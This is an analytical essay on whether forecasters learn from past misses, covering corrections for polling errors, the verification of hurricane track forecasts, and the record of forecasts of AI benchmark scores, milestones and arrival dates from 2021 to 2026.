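Suppose the error that polls share on the margin follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average miss is then 3.2 points. After an 8-point miss, the next miss will be smaller 95% of the time if the two errors are unrelated, and 88% of the time even if half of the first error carries over on average. A smaller miss the next time is therefore very weak evidence that pollsters fixed the problem.

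A fairer test is whether the next error is smaller than the ordinary 3.2 points. The American polls passed it in 2018, but in this example an average lean of less than 1 point would occur about one year in five without any improvement. According to *Past vote data outperformed the polls. How did it go so wrong?*, the 2018 results still convinced many pollsters that they had solved many of the problems of 2016, and a larger miss followed in 2020.

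Confirming that a fix made polls more accurate would take decades or even centuries of elections. If a fix cut the standard deviation of the error from 4 points to 3, a standard test would need about 95 elections before the fix and 95 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With a national election every two years, that is 190 years before the fix and 190 after. Even if the fix halved the standard deviation, the test would need about 17 elections, or 34 years, before and after.

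### When subtracting the last error helps

The simplest correction is to subtract a fraction k of the last election's error from the next election's polls. If the polls overstated the Democrats by 4 points last time, the pollster moves the new figures 4 points towards the Republicans when k is 1 and 2 points when k is 0.5.

Let e₁ be the last error and e₂ the next one. Assume that errors average zero over many elections and that each has variance σ², which is then its average squared size. Let ρ be the correlation between e₁ and e₂. It is 1 if errors always repeat, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to reverse.

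The error after the correction is e₂ − k·e₁. Its square is e₂² − 2k·e₁e₂ + k²·e₁². On average e₁² and e₂² both equal σ², and e₁e₂ equals ρσ², so the expected squared error is:

σ²(1 − 2kρ + k²)

Without a correction, the expected squared error is σ². The correction therefore helps only if k² < 2kρ, or k < 2ρ. Full correction (k = 1) helps only if ρ is above 0.5. The best choice of k is ρ, which reduces the expected squared error to σ²(1 − ρ²).

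The table converts this into the change in the typical (root mean square) error.

| Correlation between elections (ρ) | Half correction | Full correction | Best correction (k = ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% larger | 41% larger | no change |
| 0.25 | no change | 22% larger | 3% smaller |
| 0.5 | 13% smaller | no change | 13% smaller |
| 0.75 | 29% smaller | 29% smaller | 34% smaller |

When the correlation between successive errors is low, fully correcting for the last error is riskier than ignoring it. At ρ = 0.25, a pollster who ignores the last error misses a possible 3% reduction in typical error, while one who fully corrects for it makes the typical error 22% larger.

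The formula also assumes that pollsters know the size of the last error, which they don't always. Tierney and Volfovsky found that the direction of the error under the usual methods can depend on how many days of polling the researcher includes. For Pennsylvania in 2008, when early polls were included, the polls appeared to have overstated the Republican under one common method and the Democrat under another. If the uncertainty in the measured error has a standard deviation of σ/2, the best k for ρ = 0.5 falls to 0.4.

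### The rule applied to American polls since 2016

We can test full correction for the last miss using the average signed errors across all offices, where a positive number means the polls overstated the Democrats. The test starts with the 2016 error of +3.1.

| Election | Actual error | After subtracting the previous election's error | After subtracting the error from the last election of the same type |
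|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (midterm) | +0.1 | −3.0 | – |
| 2020 (presidential) | +4.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| 2022 (midterm) | −0.6 | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| 2024 (presidential) | +2.7 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| 2026 (midterm) | about −3.5 | −6.2 | −2.9 |
| Average miss | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

Subtracting the previous election's error would have nearly doubled the average miss. The miss would have been larger in four of the five elections and only slightly smaller in 2020.

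Matching presidential years to presidential years and midterms to midterms would have worked much better. Over the four elections where this is possible, it would have cut the average miss from about 2.9 points to 1.8. Most of the gain comes from 2020, when the correction would have removed 3.1 points. It would have removed less than a point in both 2024 and 2026, and made 2022 very slightly worse.

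The 2026 figure is only roughly comparable with the others. Morris averaged polls from the final three weeks, while the earlier figures, from Pasek and colleagues, use individual polls from the final two weeks. The rules rank in the same order with either Rothschild's early estimate of about 4 points for the national House vote or Morris's later estimate of 5, though both increase the 2026 error in every column.

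A more serious problem is that the matching rule comes from looking at the results. Anyone who tries enough rules on six elections will find one that fits. Matching elections by whether Trump was on the ballot fits as well as matching them by type, because both rules group these elections the same way.

The two rules would lead to opposite corrections in 2028 if Trump is not on the ballot. Matching by type would subtract the 2024 error and move the polls 2.7 points towards the Republicans, while matching by Trump's presence would subtract the 2026 error and move them 3.5 points towards the Democrats. Pasek and colleagues say it is unclear whether the presidential-year error will continue without him.

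### The same rule on longer records

Pasek and colleagues also give presidential errors back to 2000, so the matching rule can be tested on elections other than those that inspired it. The average signed errors of state polls from 2000 to 2024 were −1.7, +1.1, +0.2, −1.9, +3.3, +4.0 and +2.6 points. Subtracting the previous presidential error would have increased the miss in every election from 2004 to 2016 and reduced it only in 2020 and 2024. In 2016 it would have turned a 3.3-point error into a 5.2-point one, because the 2012 polls had erred in the opposite direction.

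The next table applies the carry-forward rule to every series of errors on the margin that has at least five elections to test. Each row gives the average miss in points.

| Polls | Elections | No correction | Half correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US president | 1940–1960 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Britain, final polls | 1997–2024 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| US president, national polls | 2004–2024 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
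| US president, state polls | 2004–2024 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| US, all offices | 2018–2026 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Correcting for the full size of the last miss never beats leaving the polls alone, and matches it only for the state polls. Correcting for half of it helps a little in Britain and in American state polls, and hurts or makes no difference elsewhere. The pollsters had already made changes before publishing these figures, so the table tests an adjustment on top of theirs. The first row mixes Gallup's quota samples with his later methods.

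The national figures depend partly on which polls are included. Pasek and colleagues put the national error in 2000 at −3.3 points, while earlier AAPOR reports put it at −1.1, mainly because those reports used only the final polls of a limited set of firms. With the −1.1 figure, correcting fully for the last miss still gives an average miss of 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 without a correction.

British polling errors since 1992 average 3.5 points towards Labour, not zero as the formula assumes, so the long-run average might be a better guide than the last error. Subtracting the average of all earlier errors since 1992 would have given a typical miss of 4.1 points instead of 4.3. The gain is tiny because this rule would have increased the 2017 error from 5.4 points to 10.

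### Isakov and Kuriwaki's correction before the 2020 vote

These tests all use results that nobody knew when the polls came out. In *Towards Principled Unskewing*, Isakov and Kuriwaki (2020) corrected polls in 12 battleground states for the errors of 2016 before the 2020 result was known.

Their method uses the data defect correlation, an idea from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. It measures how strongly answering a poll goes together with supporting a particular candidate. Meng showed that the error in a candidate's share equals:

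d × √((1 − f)/f) × s

Here d is the data defect correlation, f is the fraction of the population that answered, and s is the standard deviation of support in the population, which is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split.

A very small d produces a large error because f is so small. One 2024 survey interviewed 4,222 people in Texas, where 11.4 million voted, so the square-root term is about 52. Meng estimated d at −0.0045 for Trump's support in 2016. With that value, the survey would understate Trump's share by 0.0045 × 52 × 0.5, or 11.7 points.

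Isakov and Kuriwaki assumed that non-response among Trump supporters would be about as large as in 2016, that pollsters' weighting had not improved much, and that turnout would be similar. They warned that the assumptions "may be far from reality". Under these assumptions, Trump's share of the two-party vote rose by about 1 point in the median battleground state, and the uncertainty around it doubled. Coronell Uribe (2020), in *Harvard Researchers Warn 2016 Polling Mistakes Serve as a 'Cautionary Tale'*, reported a shift of 0.8 points from late-October polls.

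The shift was in the right direction but too small. State presidential polls overstated Biden's margin by 4.0 points on average, or about 2 points on his share, so the correction would have removed roughly 40% to 50% of the error. This is a rough comparison because it uses the median of 12 battlegrounds but the average of all state polls. Gelman gives a larger error for Michigan and Wisconsin, where his forecast with The Economist had Biden at 54% of the two-party vote and Biden won 51%.

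Doubling the uncertainty may have been more useful than moving the estimate. The Economist's model allowed for polling errors of roughly 3 points in either direction on Biden's support. Its range for his share of the national vote, 51.5% to 57.3%, included the actual 52%. A wider range would have done little harm in 2022, when the error was close to zero, whereas a further shift towards the Republicans would have increased the error.

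The correction also depended on the pollsters' own fix failing. If weighting by education had removed the error, Isakov and Kuriwaki would have corrected for it a second time, as some British firms probably did in 2017. Rabbit Hole's *The Polling Crisis* describes a small but statistically significant correlation between state polling errors in 2016 and 2020, which was larger in the Midwest. This supports the assumption that the problem persisted, but one pair of elections provides only a single observation of whether a national error repeats.

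In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) applied a similar correction to the 2024 election, using the Cooperative Election Study's interviews with 60,000 adults. Before weighting, the survey's root mean square error in Trump's state vote shares was 13 points. Subtracting the error implied by the 2016 data defect correlation reduced it to 5.

Chooi did the calculation after the vote, using only information available before it. The correction worked because the correlation had hardly changed, from −0.0045 in 2016 to −0.0044 among all respondents in 2024. Chooi warns that the correlation may shift in future elections. Trump was also on the ballot both times, so we can't tell from this test whether the correction would work for another candidate. An error of 5 points is still large compared with that of published state polls, which missed the margin by 3.0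 points in 2024, or about 1.5 points on a candidate's share.

### Fixes that lasted and fixes that reversed

The formula treats a polling error as a single quantity, but part of it may come from a lasting flaw, such as a sample that always misses poor voters, and part from events particular to that election. If the lasting part has variance B and the one-off part has variance U, the correlation between elections is B/(B + U).

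A pollster who subtracts all of the last error removes the lasting flaw but adds the last election's one-off error to the new election's. The variance changes from B + U to 2U, where B comes from the lasting flaw and U from one election's one-off error, so the correction helps only if B is larger than U. Repairing the flaw itself leaves only U, which is smaller than either total.

Gallup's quota samples leaned Republican in every election from 1936 to 1948. From 1940 to 1948, subtracting the previous election's error from each forecast would have cut his average miss from 6.6 points to 4.4. By 1952 his sampling had improved, and his final poll, counting only decided voters, understated Eisenhower's lead by 2.7 points. Subtracting the 1948 error from that poll would have increased the miss to 12.1 points.

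The fixes with the best records changed who was in the sample or matched the sample to facts pollsters could check. Gallup's improvement after the 1950s lasted for fifteen elections. British firms that recruited more politically disengaged people after 2015 contributed to polls that were accurate in 2017 before turnout weights were applied. Weighting by education did not prevent the American miss of 2020, but there is little sign that it caused an error in the other direction.

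The fixes that led to misses in the opposite direction relied on a guess about how people would behave at the next election. In 1952 Gallup assigned most undecided voters to the Democrat because they had gone that way in 1948. In 2017 British pollsters assumed young people would turn out at the low rate of 2015. In 2026 American turnout models relied on who had voted before, and missed many new and infrequent voters.

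Past-vote weighting belongs partly in both groups, since it uses a known result to guess at a new electorate. Other evidence does not fit the division. The New York Times/Siena poll moved towards weighting by past vote after 2024, yet Rothschild lists it among the five most accurate final national House polls of 2026. Turnout models based on voting records did best in 2024 but badly in 2026. The division also comes from looking back at a handful of elections, so it has the same weakness as the matching rule.

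AtlasIntel produced the 2026 ranking, put itself first and used its own projection of the final vote. Its last poll had the Democrats 14.1 points ahead, 0.3 points from that projection. AtlasIntel also stood out for accuracy in 2024, when most polls erred in the other direction. A constant partisan lean can't explain both results, though two good elections are still a short record.

### Hurricane forecasts have many more tests

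The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each storm's centre every six hours, for up to five days ahead. At the end of the season, it measures each forecast's error as the distance between the forecast position and the best estimate of where the storm went. The table uses the Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors*, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Period | 48 hours ahead | 72 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead | Number of 48-hour forecasts |
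|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 164.2 | 245.5 | – | 2,060 |
| 2000–2009 | 112.6 | 167.2 | 282.7 | 2,205 |
| 2010–2019 | 70.2 | 103.4 | 189.0 | 2,050 |
| 2020–2024 | 58.7 | 89.8 | 185.4 | 1,270 |

The average 48-hour error fell by 64% between the 1990s and 2020–2024. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) puts the fall at about 75% for forecasts of 24 to 72 hours over "the past couple of decades", but the Center's yearly figures show a fall that large only if the comparison starts around 1990. Progress has slowed, and the five-day error has barely changed since the 2010s.

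Single seasons are misleading here too. The 48-hour error rose from 68.8 nautical miles in 2012 to 102.5 in 2013, when the Center scored only 83 such forecasts, and fell to 64.8 in 2014. Someone who introduced a new method after the 2013 season could easily have credited it with the improvement.

The Center can separate better forecasting from easier storms. It compares its errors with those of a simple model called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which the official forecast beats this baseline:

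skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 200 miles and the official forecast by 50, skill is 75%. Forecasters can rerun the baseline on storms from decades ago to compare old and new seasons fairly. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) found that the 347 official Atlantic forecasts in 2024 had record-low average track errors at every range. Errors from the baseline, CLIPER5, were also 3% to 11% below their five-year average, which suggests the storms were slightly easier to predict. Skill at 48 hours was 77%, so easier storms explain only a small part of the accuracy.

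Pollsters have no equivalent baseline for how hard an election is to predict. The closest they can come to rerunning past polls is to reweight the old interviews, and outsiders can do that only when firms volunteer their data.

Counting forecasts overstates the number of independent tests, because successive forecasts for the same storm share many errors. The 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 covered only 13 named storms, plus any weaker systems. The problem is much greater for polls, since most polls in an election share much of their error.

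Much of the improvement in hurricane forecasts probably comes from better computer models. The official forecasts have lately been about as skilful as the best combinations of those models. Regular scoring helps forecasters find out quickly which models to trust. For example, Cangialosi and colleagues report that in 2025, the first season in which the Center used AI models in its daily work, Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official forecasts at ranges of 12 to 72 hours.

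Hurricane forecasters also correct for past errors successfully. The Corrected Consensus Approach combines several models according to their past performance and tries to remove each one's usual bias. In 2025 it was the most accurate of the main combined models at every forecast range. This is similar to subtracting the last error, except that it can estimate each model's bias from many forecasts.

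The average direction of the Center's own errors was much less stable. Its longer-range forecasts tended to place storms too far south or south-southwest in 2024 and too far northeast or east-northeast in 2025. Moving the 2025 tracks north to correct for the previous season would have made them worse.

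## Forecasts of AI test scores and milestones from 2021 to 2026

AI companies publish new test results every few months, so people who forecast those results can learn from a miss much sooner than pollsters can. Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters to predict AI systems' scores on standard tests and the dates of milestones, and have later checked the predictions. Most forecasts were too low. Some later rounds came much closer, and a few forecasts were too high.

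### The first round missed by 38 points

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. The two tests that became best known were MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters competed for $5,000 on each question through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

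Forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% in 2021 to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU, where the best system reached 67.5%. Both results fell in the far tails of their forecast distributions. Their forecasts were also slightly too low on a video-recognition test, but too high on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

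The MATH forecast missed by so much because Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on June 30, the day the question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been almost 6 points too high instead of too low. But the forecasters had expected 21% by June 2023 and just over 50% by 2025, so Minerva still reached its score about three years earlier than they had forecast.

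Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some of the ranges too narrow. But the limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without the limit, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts were too ambitious.

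### The second round was closer

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), published in July 2022, gives a forecast of the record score on the MATH test in June 2023. The record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% in another year. Progress on earlier tests had often slowed after a big jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. A list of likely technical improvements also pointed to 71%. Steinhardt noted that past underestimates were a reason to go higher, and settled on 73% after seeing a median of 74% on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts.

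| Test and date | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 too low |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 5.5 too low |
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt, 2022 | 73% | 69.6% | 3.4 too high |
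| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus, 2022 | 74% | 69.6% | 4.4 too high |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2022 | 72.5% | about 86% | about 14 too low |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt, 2022 | 82% | about 86% | about 4 too low |

Hypermind's forecasters missed the June 2023 MATH score by 48.6 points in their first forecast and by 5.5 points when they forecast it again a year later. Most of the improvement came from starting at a newer record score. Assuming in July 2022 that the record would stay at 50.3% would have given an error of 19.3 points, so the newer record accounts for about 29 points of the improvement, and forecasting growth from there accounts for the other 14.

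The MMLU result was again far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. About a month before the question closed, Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low, because a system combining the strengths of two existing models would already have scored 74.2%. Steinhardt's own MMLU forecast was much more accurate, but no more accurate than extending the earlier pace of 1.2 points a month for a year, which would have given 81.9%.

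*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) also checks whether the reasoning behind the MATH forecast was right. Most of the improvements Steinhardt listed happened, and they plausibly had roughly the expected effects. Steinhardt had forgotten that companies would train larger models on more data, and that the next record-holder might lack some of Minerva's advantages. The forecast was close partly because these two mistakes had opposite effects.

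### Tests underestimated, other measures overestimated

Larger sets of forecasts were also too low on test scores, but not on everything else. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared the forecasts with the outcomes for the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no tendency to be too high or too low. Forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers in various AI subfields. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance.

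Prieto doubts that some of these other measures track AI progress. The list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

These forecasts were less accurate than those from a round in late 2019 and early 2020. Metaculus's score rises with the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and is zero for a forecaster who treats every outcome as equally likely. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 1.77 on the earlier round's 11 numerical questions and 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions. The earlier participants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and they answered different questions, so the drop may not mean that forecasting got worse. Their forecasts did not lean toward expecting progress to be too fast or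 too slow. A 2021 review of 64 AI questions had found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began as Steinhardt's first results came in. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. At least one participant knew that the MATH forecast had been too low and called the miss "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

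The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
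| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one test than to four, much like polls that share an error. Suppose each figure is the chance of progress at least that fast. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. If a single advance caused all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is still a large miss.

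Forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their AI errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

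Individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The most accurate participants held no distinctive view of long-term risks.

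### The 2025 survey: close on tests, far off on revenue

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people for their forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected very advanced AI within about fifteen years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The table gives the median forecasts and uses the starting scores that forecasters saw after the survey was updated for o3, a new OpenAI model.

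| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
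| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points too high |

Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

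The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still submitting forecasts, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors largely offset each other, and the pooled forecast was 40%. Epoch AI describes the later forecasts as slightly over-updated. But the 25% score came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, measured no more than 18.7% for the same model. Some of the later forecasters' overestimate may therefore come from starting with a score that was too high.

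Many respondents forecast Cybench scores that were too low because they did not extend existing trends, or thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skill. Those whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high expected scores to keep climbing towards the ceiling.

The revenue miss was larger. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. The $4.7 billion starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. A forecast of no change in public attention would have missed by about 0.2 points instead of 1.4.

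Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Answering 50% each time would have produced a slightly lower average squared error, 0.250 instead of 0.258.

Fewer than half the respondents also gave 80% ranges. For the five tests, these ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, although the OSWorld figure may predate the correction. That is much better than in the first Hypermind round. The ranges for revenue contained the result only 58% of the time.

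### Forecasts that AI overtook within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters every month. Few of its questions have resolved, but some forecasts are already out of date. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

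A reader commented on the article that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the jump looks bigger than it was. The 2030 forecast was still about five years too slow.

In April and May 2026, the panel made a similar forecast about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). With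 more than seven months left, the forecast was almost certain to end up too low.

By then, panellists who had also answered nine months earlier had raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters had started lower, so the gap between the groups narrowed.

### The Millennium Prize problems

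In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

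Two of the problems were solved within fifteen months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had given the model all six remaining problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

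On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, certified it as correct the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check found no errors.

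LEAP's forecasts for 2027 will nevertheless score well, because the Clay Institute has to accept a solution before awarding a prize and waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains these rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030. The earliest possible award date for either proof is now late 2028. The only award so far came seven years after publication, and the same delay would push the next one to 2033, so the 2030 question could also resolve as "no". The Institute has already said that it won't pay for the Riemann proof until mathematicians understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

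The panellists' reasons are a better guide to what they got wrong. Many with low forecasts argued that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, or that current language models could not make deep conceptual breakthroughs and would need an entirely new design. Many with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. A different company solved Navier–Stokes about twenty months after his statement. On the mathematics alone, the most optimistic quarter of experts thought the outcome at least five times as likely as the most pessimistic quarter did.

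Other forecasters were also surprised. In November 2025, 230 people gave a 38% chance on isinlor's Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires a system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 people. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters were still predicting 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis a week before the proof. If so, they expected to wait another nine years even after Navier–Stokes had been solved.

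### Did later rounds improve?

The skill measure from hurricane forecasting also works for AI forecasts, with "no change" from the latest figure as the baseline.

| Forecast | Error of "no change" | Error of the forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 (Hypermind) | 43.4 points | 37.6 points | 13% |
| MATH, 2023 (Hypermind) | 19.3 points | 5.5 points | 72% |
| MMLU, 2023 (Hypermind) | about 19 points | about 14 points | about 26% |
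| Four tests scored in per cent, 2025 (AI Digest) | 30.3 points | 10.1 points | 67% |
| AI company revenue, 2025 (AI Digest) | $25.7bn | $14.4bn | 44% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro hard problems, 2026 (LEAP) | at least 27 points | at least 19 points | under 30% |

Forecasts of test scores a year ahead were clearly better in 2023 and 2025 than in 2022, but the improvement was not steady, and the forecasts in the latest row are among the worst. Shorter horizons do not explain the gain on MATH, since the forecasts in both rounds were made a little under a year ahead. Prieto also found no strong evidence that accuracy in the Metaculus tournament was worse on questions about two years out than on those under a year.

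Part of the pattern may come from how test scores grow. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly quadruple every year. Starting at 2%, its score would rise to 7.5%, 25%, 57% and 84% over four years. A forecaster who always adds last year's gain to the current score would predict 13% for the second year, which is 12 points too low, 42% for the third, 15 points too low, and 89% for the fourth, 5 points too high. The forecasts go from too low to too high even though the method and the pace of progress stay the same.

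Several real forecasts were too low when a benchmark's record score was low, or too high when it was already high. Forecasters were too low on MATH, Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro, where the record was 35% or less, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where it was already above 70%. The exceptions were MMLU, where forecasts were too low even though the record stood at 67.5% in 2022, and FrontierMath, where forecasts made after o3 were too high even though the starting score was 24%.

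Better methods probably helped too, but there is little evidence for this. Steinhardt's careful forecast covered two scores, and a trend line did as well on one of them. Different people also took part in each round, which could have produced the same improvement without any learning. AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and were unusually willing to forecast rapid progress, while LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy researchers.

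Forecasts of milestones did not improve. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold. Three years later, LEAP's experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and it solved one within a year. Forecasters can correct their predictions of test scores as the scores rise, as they did after Minerva, but they have no intermediate scores to learn from before an unsolved problem is solved.

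AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have repeated the 2025 survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts until January 25, and the questions cover the state of AI at the end of the year. Three of the project's staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. If they take part again, their scores will be an early test of whether the same people can forecast accurately two years in a row.

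## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and of its risks

People who forecast AI test scores usually find out within a year or two how far off they were. Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AI will outperform human experts at nearly everything, or of whether it will cause a global catastrophe, because neither has happened.

Until AI reaches the ability a forecast describes, the forecast can be proven wrong only by being too early. Roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Forecasts that are too late haven't failed yet, so a list of failed predictions can't show whether forecasters in general expect AI too soon.

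A single probability is even harder to check. If someone gives a 50% chance that AI will match human experts by the end of 2030, the usual score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, will be 0.25 whether or not it happens.

For now, researchers can examine how forecasters revise their dates and how well they predict intermediate results. Dates can move later without any news. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median wait is five years. If a year passes and advanced AI hasn't arrived, the median wait is still five years, so the forecast date moves a year later.

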